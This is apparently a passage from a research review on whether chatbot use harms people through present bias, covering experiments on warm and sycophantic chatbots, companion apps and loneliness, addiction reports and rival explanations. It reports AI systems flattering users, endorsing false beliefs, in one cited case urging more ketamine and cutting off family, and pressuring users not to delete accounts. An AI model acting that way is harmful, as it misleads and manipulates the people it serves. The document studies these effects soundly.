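In the beta-delta model, a rejected alternative has no effect on the value of the other options. With β = 0.7, doing the short project alone is worth 0.4 and the long project alone is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Both values stay the same when AI becomes available. A present-biased researcher may well use the AI, but one who decides against it will still prefer the long project.

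A sophisticated person's choices can depend on how they expect to behave later, as with the analyst who foresees handing over every report. Such expectations cannot cause a reversal here, because both unaided projects offer the same chance to become skilled and so lead to the same future.

A reversal also requires each increase in temptation to add more to the effort of resisting than the last. If effort rose in a straight line with temptation, AI would reduce the value of both unaided projects by the same amount, 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and their ranking would not change. Fudenberg and Levine do not test whether effort actually rises with the square of temptation.

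A version of the chess experiment could test whether the button affects how people play even when they don't press it. Researchers could show the button in some games and hide it in others, then compare moves in positions where hardly anybody presses it. If players settled for quick, obvious moves more often when the button was on the screen, its presence would be affecting their play. Present bias alone predicts no difference. One player told the researchers, "I want to think for myself, not use the button", which may mean that ignoring it took effort, but could equally mean that the player disliked being helped.

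### How a temptation can encourage learning

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, AI can lead people to acquire skills they would otherwise have avoided. Becoming skilled has a drawback because a skilled researcher could always earn a payoff of 1 immediately, so sticking with a long project takes more effort.

Suppose the long project is much more valuable, with G = 4, and resisting is very tiring, with α = 3.6. Without AI, an unskilled researcher who works on long projects gets 0.4 × 4 − 3.6 × 0.4² = 1.024 per period. A skilled researcher would get only 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 from a long project and would therefore choose short ones, which yield 1. Since 1.024 is more than 1, the researcher prefers to remain unskilled.

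AI makes remaining unskilled less attractive. An unskilled researcher's best option is now to give the long project to AI, for a payoff of 0.8 × 4 − 3.6 × 0.8² = 0.896 per period. A patient researcher will work alone for one unpleasant period to become skilled and get 1 per period from then on. With these numbers, that requires a discount factor above about 0.91.

The researcher ends up more skilled but slightly worse off, with 1 per period instead of 1.024. An observer who measured only skill would mistake this for a benefit. The effect also seems to need rather special circumstances. With success chances of 0.4 and 0.8, Fudenberg and Levine's condition for it holds only if G is above 3.75, and when G is 4, α has to lie between about 3.44 and 3.75.

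The basic model assumes that using AI teaches nothing, so none of these cases describes the Middlebury students who learned more with AI. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that the model cannot represent a well-designed AI tutor, and they present a more general version in which people can learn while using AI. In one example, an unskilled researcher succeeds 90% of the time with AI and 10% of the time alone, and has a 99% chance of becoming skilled after a period of using AI. Even a very patient researcher with perfect self-control would use AI in this case.

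## Do flattering and companion chatbots give comfort now at a later cost?

Researchers can measure what students have lost by relying on a chatbot by testing them without it. They have no such test for friendship or loneliness, so they have asked people to talk to chatbots for several weeks and report how they feel. The most detailed trial of this kind, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

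Kirk and colleagues gave every participant the same language model, Llama 3.1, but varied how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship with the user. They did this with a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its replies in one direction. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotion and show a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each participant used the model at one of five strengths, from −1 to +1, for the whole month. The warmer settings were also more sycophantic. On tests of sycophancy, the model scored 37% at a strength of −1.5 and 89% at +1.5, which are slightly outside the range used in the trial.

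Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether each person discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The memory made little difference to most results. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play long after he has stopped enjoying it. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of habits, this would mean that the immediate benefit b shrinks while σk, the unpleasantness of going without, grows.

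Kirk and colleagues measured how much people liked the chatbot by asking them to rate it from 0 to 100 after each conversation. In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people tired of the warm models and grew to like the cold ones. They rated warm and cold models about equally helpful throughout. A developer who compared the models after one session would have overestimated how much more people would enjoy the warm ones a month later.

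People preferred moderate warmth, at a strength of about 0.5, to the most effusive setting. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer. The median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at a strength of 0.28.

The main measure of wanting was "separation distress", how far people agreed each week that they felt sad that their conversations were over. It was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with warm models than with cold ones. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all the models, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly reflect the end of a pleasant routine. (93% said they had enjoyed the study.)

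Other signs of attachment were mixed. After a month with a warm model, people rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used a cold one. A single session had no such effect. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot instead of leaving immediately. On average, this was about as common with cold models as with warm ones.

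Kirk and colleagues then looked at how each person's liking and wanting had changed over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. But this figure counts only the direction of change, so it could include people whose feelings shifted very slightly. The pattern was also common with cold models. There was one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, which implies a rise from about 21% to about 25%, so most of these cases cannot be due to the chatbot's warmth. The difference was larger between emotional conversations with a warm model and political conversations with a cold one, with one extra case for every 11 people, or a rise from about 18% to 27%.

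### Was anybody worse off after a month?

Warm models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones did, though this advantage shrank over the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health, which covered wellbeing, anxiety and depression, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of the warm models (−0.02 to 0.10).

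These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average harm or benefit from warmth over four weeks. The trial therefore supports the prediction that a warm chatbot appeals at once and becomes harder to leave, but not that this harms users later. If people become attached to an otherwise harmless chatbot, the only downsides are the time they spend on it and the sadness of stopping.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one session, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken the place of something more beneficial rather than doing direct harm. This is tentative because they did not randomly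 assign people to the two trials.

### Flattery and the people one knows

A chatbot could also change how people feel about their friends. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 Americans. In the first, people looked to those close to them, more than to AI, for understanding and validation. In the second, a sycophantic chatbot provided more of both than a neutral one. In the third, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of these chatbots, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

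The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. A control group had no chatbot, while the others had 12 conversations with one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which easy agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

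If the effect is real, immediate feedback would not reveal the harm, because people rated the conversations highly and would hardly notice a change of 0.19 points in their social satisfaction, let alone attribute it to a chatbot. But the evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to examine social satisfaction, but it was not one of their four main outcomes. Only one of those four clearly changed. People became almost as inclined to seek advice from the sycophantic chatbot as from friends and family. The chatbot did not detectably affect how well they felt other people understood them, their intellectual humility or how they rated themselves against the average person. It also made no difference to their emotional wellbeing.

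The social satisfaction scores of 5.51 and 5.70 also both come from chatbot users. The control group did not fill in the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction, so the sycophantic chatbot may have lowered it or the neutral one may have raised it.

Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends did. Friends scored only 0.13 points higher than the chatbot in the sycophantic group, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group, and this gap statistically accounted for about two fifths of the difference in satisfaction. The chatbot does not seem to have turned people against whoever they were in conflict with. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more.

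In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three styles, without being told which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, against 33% expected by chance. This is better evidence of a preference for flattery than the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which each person saw only one style. Those who chose the sycophantic style tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. However, each conversation lasted only three turns, and people chose before they could act on any of the advice.

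### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Several studies have found that chatbots reduce loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, published as a working paper in 2024 and in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026, reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and that people felt relief over a week of use. Participants underestimated how much it would help. If that is typical, some lonely people may use companion chatbots too little, although the usual worry is that people use them too much.

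PsyPost describes another trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 120 severely lonely college students to use Replika or join a control group, and reported that Replika eased loneliness. The Replika users followed a detailed plan that included academic help and psychological assessments as well as conversation, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from companionship. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a New York pilot with nearly 1,000 older adults that also reported a fall in loneliness.

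Other trials found no lasting benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes one in which first-year students at the University of British Columbia spent two weeks texting a caring chatbot called Sam, texting another student they did not know, or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. PsyPost reports that texting Sam improved students' moods straight away, but after two weeks they were as lonely as the diary writers. Loneliness fell only among those who had texted another student.

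In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks on either Replika or word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or relationships. Replika users felt a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

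When Guingrich and Graziano followed up four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players said they had kept playing, but only 22% of the Replika users said they had kept using the chatbot. Companion chatbots do not seem especially habit-forming for most people who try them because a researcher asks them to.

However, the trial was too small to rule out modest harm. With fewer than 80 people in each group, it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size Ibrahim and colleagues found for social satisfaction.

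The largest experiment found that personal conversations with AI did harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants. The chatbot group found the conversations pleasant but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. The preregistered experiment found harmful effects in every category of outcome.

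This is the clearest evidence so far of pleasant conversations followed by a loss. It does not necessarily conflict with the Replika trial, because this experiment had 80 times as many people and could detect much smaller effects. With about 6,000 people in each group, it could reliably detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, so the loss could be small even though the result is clear.

Another possible cause is talking about oneself every day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". A daily diary about the same problems might do that too, and the control group had no equivalent task. Kirk and colleagues' finding that emotional conversations were slightly worse than political ones would fit this explanation. Researchers could test it by asking a third group to write about personal matters without AI. Eating alone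 is harder to explain this way, unless people who dwell on their problems also go out less.

### Heavy users and changing preferences

People who use chatbots a lot tend to be lonelier, but that does not show which causes which. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

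Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues controlled for their starting scores. But participants chose how much time to spend, and somebody whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore chatted more. Guingrich and Graziano also point out that these associations were small. Across all participants, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. The study had no group that went without ChatGPT, so holidays or the season may have caused these changes.

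The experiment's engaging voice also raised use without any clear harm. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with it and 4.4 with text, yet for a given amount of time, those with the voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent. The comparison is imperfect because the voice itself affected how long people talked. The advantages of voice faded among heavier users.

Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on the chatbot. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that after a month of personal conversations, people's preference for discussing personal issues with a human had fallen by 10.3% and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. Neither changed much among people who discussed non-personal topics. Because participants were randomly assigned their topics, the personal conversations probably caused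 the shift. The shift isn't necessarily harmful, since someone who has found a useful new source of support may reasonably want to use it again. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to Hedrih's (2026) summary, loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may in turn make them lonelier. One of the researchers told 404 Media that chatbots might be "social junk food", but warned against calling the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could be causing both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

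### People who say they are addicted

Trials of ordinary adults reveal little about the few who get into serious trouble. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums where people described their own addictive use. They identified three types:

- "Escapist roleplay", in which people lose themselves in fictional worlds.
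- "Pseudosocial companion", in which the chatbot acts as a friend or partner.
- "Epistemic rabbit hole", in which people keep asking questions and following up the answers.

According to Shen and colleagues, in all the types a chatbot gives people exactly what they want for almost no effort. Many of the accounts describe conflict with the rest of life, or relapse after an attempt to stop. Relapse is especially relevant because someone who resolves to quit and then goes back has not followed their own plan.

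These accounts can show what the problem is like but not how common it is. Shen and colleagues found the forums by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", then ranked the posts by how closely they matched the topic. People who used a chatbot heavily and were happy with it were unlikely to appear. So were people who had a problem but had not recognised it, as the theory expects of a fully naive person. Some of the writers may also have been depressed or isolated before they began. Shen and colleagues cite critics who doubt that "addiction" is the right word, because there is little evidence that chatbot use impairs people's lives.

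The design of some products may make quitting harder. Shen and colleagues quote a message in which Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, warned users who were about to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

### Averages can hide serious harm

A chatbot can seriously harm a minority of users even if its average effect is close to zero. If emotional health fell by half a standard deviation in 5% of people and stayed the same in everybody else, the average would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations, which is well within the margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Rarer harms are even harder to detect. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 1,000, there would be a 37% chance of no such case in a trial that gave it to 1,000 people. Among 100 million users, the same rate would mean 100,000 crises.

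It is not yet clear who is most at risk. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattery had stronger effects on people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI. Guingrich and Graziano classed 31 of their Replika users as vulnerable because of signs such as loneliness, low self-esteem and mental health problems, but these users did not report larger effects on their social lives than the others. Fang and colleagues found that people who tended to become strongly attached to others were lonelier after the month, and that people who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent. They describe these results as exploratory. The students who used Replika in the other trial were severely lonely, yet reportedly benefited.

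None of this rules out danger for people in crisis. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, gave them a button to report harm and monitored them throughout. They note that the lawsuits over chatbots followed the deaths of young users, whom their trial did not include.

### A month is a short time

If loneliness builds up like the lost skill in the earlier example of the analyst, a four-week trial would catch only the start of it. Suppose that each week of chatbot use weakens a person's friendships by the same small amount, and that 97.5% of the accumulated damage survives from one week to the next. After t weeks, the damage will have reached this share of its eventual level:

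1 − 0.975ᵗ

That is about 10% after four weeks and 73% after a year. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations after a month, too small for almost any trial to detect, would eventually grow to about 0.2.

The harm might also stop growing, or never start. Warm chatbots became less engaging within a month, and most of the Replika users stopped using it when the trial ended. The researchers had paid them to continue, so a trial like this can overstate the harm to people who would soon have lost interest. But ten minutes a day is a weak test of the harm to people who would have used a chatbot for an hour every night. Newer models may also have different effects from Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which Kirk, Ibrahim and Fang and their colleagues used.

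The trials also don't directly test for an internality, because they tested what happens when researchers tell people to use a chatbot. No participant decided in advance how much to chat, or how warm the chatbot should be, and then had the chance to change their mind in the moment. Even the loneliness that Fréget and colleagues found could therefore be a side effect that people would overlook, one they would knowingly accept, or a reason for most of them to stop.

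## Is present bias the cause, or are users mistaken, changed or content?

A person can keep using a chatbot that leaves them worse off for reasons other than present bias. They may not know about the harm, or may trust the chatbot too much. Using it may have changed what they want. They may have weighed the harm and accepted it, or they may feel unable to stop while everyone around them keeps using it. These people could all have the same hours of use, ratings and return visits, but they would need different help. A time limit, for example, suits someone who keeps breaking their own plans but does little for someone with false beliefs about the chatbot.

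### Mistaken about the chatbot

Some of the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues studied had adopted false beliefs that Claude supported, and had acted on them by moving home, ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Unlike the people who regretted sending Claude's drafts, most of these users still held the belief. They had not broken a plan, because at no point had they seen a cost. (Some may have realised their mistake later, outside the conversation.)

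The best-known cases are more extreme. Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a model in which even a user who reasons perfectly can end up in a similar state.

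The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the model the claim is true, but the user starts out 50% sure. Each of 100 rounds then has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, at random but in line with their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
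3. With probability π (pi), the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

In the first version, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each report then shifts the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so one report moves them from 50% to 60%. To become 99% sure of the false view, they need 12 more reports in favour of it than against it. An impartial chatbot will very rarely produce that, since most of its reports favour the truth. With a sycophantic chatbot, a user who happens to voice the false view early on receives support for it, becomes more likely to voice it again, and then receives more support.

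Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. When every answer was sycophantic, half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a false claim. Even when only 10% of answers were sycophantic, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Preventing the chatbot from making things up made this less common but did not eliminate it. If each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim, a truthful chatbot that chooses between two pieces can support the claim in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for one that chooses at random.

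Nobody in this model is impatient or tempted, so more self-control would not help. But the user is "ideal" only in that they reason perfectly from their assumptions, which include the false one that the chatbot is impartial.

A second version therefore warns the user, who now knows how sycophantic answers work but not how often this chatbot gives them (π), and tries to infer π and the truth together. Warned users went wrong much less often, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they still did so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels of π, the flattery was so regular that users noticed it and stopped trusting the answers. Warned users found selective truths harder to detect than inventions.

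Bayes' rule keeps the warned user's risk small. Someone who starts out 50% sure of a falsehood and correctly understands the chatbot's methods can become 99% sure of it in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. That could still be a lot of people if hundreds of millions use chatbots. We can't use the model to estimate how often real people go wrong, because they reason less well than the model's user but can also ask a friend.

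Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found a similar pattern when they gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle about discovering the rule behind a number sequence. People usually start with too narrow a guess, and examples that fit the guess seem to confirm it. An ordinary language model hindered discovery of the rule and raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

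If the problem is ignorance, a warning should help. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people. A label disclosing only that they were dealing with an AI had no detectable effect. Labels about sycophancy changed how people saw the chatbot and reduced their dependence on it, but did not reduce its influence on them. Users may still be mistaken, because a general warning doesn't let them tell whether a particular answer is flattery. Warned users in the simulations have the same problem. Giving people an independent opinion on their own case and seeing whether they change their minds would be more informative.

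### Do people allow for flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that flattery distorted people's choices less than most researchers expected. Each of their 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest some money, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or how large a tax bill would be. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, talk for about three minutes to a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, or talk to a version told to make them feel confident in their leaning. If chatbots push people further in the direction they already favour, conversations should widen the gap between people who lean opposite ways.

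The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised favouring the user's leaning, but it still narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the gap would widen. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of considerations favoured the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as without AI. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

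Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users expect some flattery and correct for it. Suppose that one user thinks the answer to a question is 40 and another thinks it is 60. The chatbot's evidence points to 50, but it shades its answer by 5 towards each user, so one receives 45 and the other 55. Both users give the chatbot's answer and their own view equal weight:

| Shading towards each user | Shading that users expect | Answers they receive | Decisions | Gap (20 at the start) |
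|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 45 and 55 | 45 and 55 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 45 and 55 | 42.5 and 57.5 | 15 |
| 12 | 0 | 38 and 62 | 39 and 61 | 22 |

Users in the first row undo the shading, read both answers as 50, and each move half of the way towards it. Unsuspecting users move less, but the chatbot still brings them closer together if the shading is mild. In general:

Change in gap = w × [2(f − f̂) − g]

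Here w is the weight on the chatbot's answer, f is the actual shading, f̂ is the shading users expect, and g is the initial gap. The gap widens only if the unexpected part of the shading is more than half of g.

This model fits two of the results. Extra flattery weakened the convergence, and people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less often. Frequent users may have learned to expect flattery, although they probably differ in other ways as well.

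Participants also rated the more sycophantic version as slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study preferred the sycophantic style, but that study compared it with neutral and challenging chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with an even more flattering one, so people may like some flattery but not unlimited amounts.

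Spending three minutes on a tax bill is also very different from spending weeks talking about a false universe. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could distort people's choices more on matters closer to their identity. Their evidence makes it unlikely that ordinary users are generally helpless against flattery, but an average over 30 everyday decisions would not reveal a rare spiral.

### When use changes what people want

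Calling a choice a mistake requires a stable standard to judge it by. In explanations based on present bias, that standard is what the person wanted when planning ahead. It may shift if months of using an assistant change what the person wants.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers of AI systems should stop treating preferences as fixed. On their account, a person has several layers of preference, from passing urges to lasting values. All of these change over time, and people form them partly through the tools they use. In most mathematical models of AI systems, what the user wants is a constant. Kanwal and Tran make it a variable, θ (theta), whose next value depends on its present value, on the person's circumstances and beliefs, and on what the AI does and how it presents it. A system's influence at time t is then a distance:

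Influence = d(expected θₜ with the system, expected θₜ without it)

An AI tutor, for example, might be compared with a human tutor rather than with no tutor at all. Kanwal and Tran do not regard influence as bad in itself, and they offer a framework rather than measurements.

Suppose that in January a woman values a Friday evening with friends at 10 and one with a companion chatbot at 6. By July, after months of use, the values are 7 and 8. In January she plans to see her friends and does so, and in July she plans to talk to the chatbot and does so. Her preferences have changed but she has kept to her plans, although in January she might have been dismayed by her July choice. If she were present-biased instead, she would still plan in July to see her friends on Friday, but would change her mind when Friday came. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking for her plans repeatedly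 over the year and checking whether she follows them.

For the same reason, habit formation alone is not an error. Someone may buy a piano because they expect practice to make playing more enjoyable. A habit involves a mistake only if people fail to foresee it, which is projection bias, or foresee it but give too little weight to its later harms.

It is hard to tell a change in what people want from a change in what they believe. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments in which people said whether they would rather tell an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

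About 68% of the AI group had wanted an AI at the start, and five minutes with a chatbot hardly changed that share. In the human group, the share started at about 62% and then fell, which accounts for most of the difference between the groups. People in the human group had found the stranger much less judgemental than they expected. Some people may therefore turn to chatbots because they overestimate how much other people will judge them.

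Shi and colleagues also give new figures from the month-long ChatGPT experiment with 981 people. Across all topics, the share who would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would discuss them with a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among people free to talk to ChatGPT about anything, the share open to AI rose from 24.9% to 34.4%, so the rise occurred even without instructions to discuss personal matters. Participants could choose both options, so if they had only learned that ChatGPT listens well, their interest in AI could have risen without their interest in humans falling. This makes the fall a slightly better sign of changed preferences than the rise, though people who find a good new confidant may just need their old ones less.

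### Content with the bargain

Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction gives a more favourable account of heavy use. In the stock model, it corresponds to setting β to 1 and assuming that people foresee their habit, so they take full account of the future harm from each use.

A widower might get 12 units of pleasure from an evening's conversation with a companion chatbot, while each conversation does 10 units of harm to his later evenings. He starts because 12 is more than 10. A year later the pleasure has fallen to 9, but going without would now leave him 4 units worse off through loneliness and restlessness. He continues because the total benefit of 13 is still more than 10. He enjoys the chatbot less and would miss it more, which Kirk and colleagues treated as a sign of dependency. But if he expected all this at the start, he has made no mistake by his own standards.

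Becker and Murphy accepted that addicts are often unhappy, but argued that unhappiness, for instance after a divorce or losing a job, makes relief more valuable, and that addicts would be even unhappier without it. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) quotes a Replika user who made a similar judgement: "I know I'm addicted to the app but who cares". The user credited the app with healing them.

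Lonely or ashamed people may have the most to gain. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that people underestimated the relief a companion would bring. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026) surveyed users of an AI mental health tool, who found it more helpful if shame or poor access had put them off ordinary therapy. Some people also recognise flattery and value it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy, of which 10% welcomed it and 9% expressed serious concern.

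The experiment by Fréget and colleagues, in which personal conversations with AI made people lonelier, counts only partly against this view, because the participants were told to have the conversations and the view concerns people who choose them. That difference matters, since Shi and colleagues found that people rated AI support above human support only if they had asked for an AI and got one. However, people gave these ratings straight after a conversation, so the ratings don't show whether they were lonelier a month later. The view also fits poorly with the Reddit users in Shen and colleagues' study who resolved to quit and then relapsed.

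Those users' regrets would normally be good evidence that something had gone wrong. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, give a reason for caution about what people say they want. In their conjoint experiment, 1,989 Americans judged hypothetical AI systems with varying features, designed for administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship or romance. Practical uses attracted the most interest and romance the least. Making the systems free raised interest sharply, but less for friendship and romance, which suggests that something other than money was holding people back.

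Respondents also thought other people would be more interested than they were themselves, and the difference was largest for the purposes they rated lowest. Ash and colleagues infer that stigma leads people to understate their own interest. When they correct for this, the estimated consumer surplus of a free romantic companion (its value to people beyond what they pay) becomes positive.

This inference is plausible but not secure. Respondents may have sincerely thought that other people were lonelier than they were, in which case they were hiding nothing. The products were also hypothetical. Even if the stigma is real and is removed from the calculation, users still experience it, and the shame it causes is a downside of using the product. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one person with an AI partner described watching videos that mocked people like them and feeling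 "ashamed and embarrassed".

The study still weakens self-reported overuse as evidence for an internality, since someone who tells a researcher that they talk to their companion too much may be giving the respectable answer. A private offer with real consequences would be better evidence. A user who is content but embarrassed may claim to want less, then turn down a free limit that nobody else would know about. A fully naive present-biased user would also turn it down, but would underestimate their future use, while a content user should predict it about correctly.

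### Using it because others do

Some people use a product mainly because they don't want to be the only one without it. Suppose a student values a world without TikTok at $0, being on it with everybody else at −$10, and being the only one left out at −$65. The student would pay up to $55 to be on TikTok when everybody else is, even though they would prefer that it did not exist.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this among American college students. According to Brookings (2026), the students would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of TikTok with its existing users, and $39 with fewer users. TikTok and Instagram made the students better off by the usual measure, but worse off once Bursztyn and colleagues counted the harm to people who stay away.

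Private conversations with a companion chatbot do not fit this pattern well, since people can enjoy them just as much if their friends never use one. Ash and colleagues describe romantic companions as the reverse of the social media trap, because social pressure discourages people from using something they might value.

Schoolwork is different because parents respond to social pressure. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, by Bursztyn and others, social forces raised parents' willingness to pay for AI for their teenage children by more than 60%. Information about possible harms worsened parents' opinion of AI and made them more inclined to ban it in schools, but did not change how much they were willing to pay. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) explains that parents worry about their children's learning but do not want them to fall behind. Because the parent chooses and the child bears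 the later harm, this is not strictly an internality. A person under this kind of pressure would refuse a limit on themselves alone but welcome a rule for everybody, whereas a present-biased person who knows their weakness wants a limit on themselves even if nobody else has one.

### Which explanation fits which harm?

Lost sleep remains the clearest case of present bias. Lost skill is also a case when learners know that a shortcut will leave them less skilled, as the chess players said they did. At school and at work, competition may explain lost skill better. Dependence and weakened friendships fit changed preferences, though people who did not foresee the change were also mistaken. A lonely person may instead have knowingly accepted dependence as part of a trade-off.

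Poor decisions after flattery and unwarranted confidence are mainly matters of mistaken belief. Delusions are too, and a failure of self-control explains them especially poorly. Someone who thinks they have made a great mathematical discovery would choose in advance to keep talking about it and would not want a limit. Present bias could still add to the danger by keeping people in the conversation longer, since each further round in Chandra and colleagues' model is another chance to reach 99% confidence in a false belief.

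No single test separates all five explanations. Wanting a limit, for example, may only mean that a person finds temptation tiring to resist. The combination of results is more informative:

| Explanation | Specific information about the harm | A free, private limit | Forecasts of own use | After two months without the chatbot | Harms that fit best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
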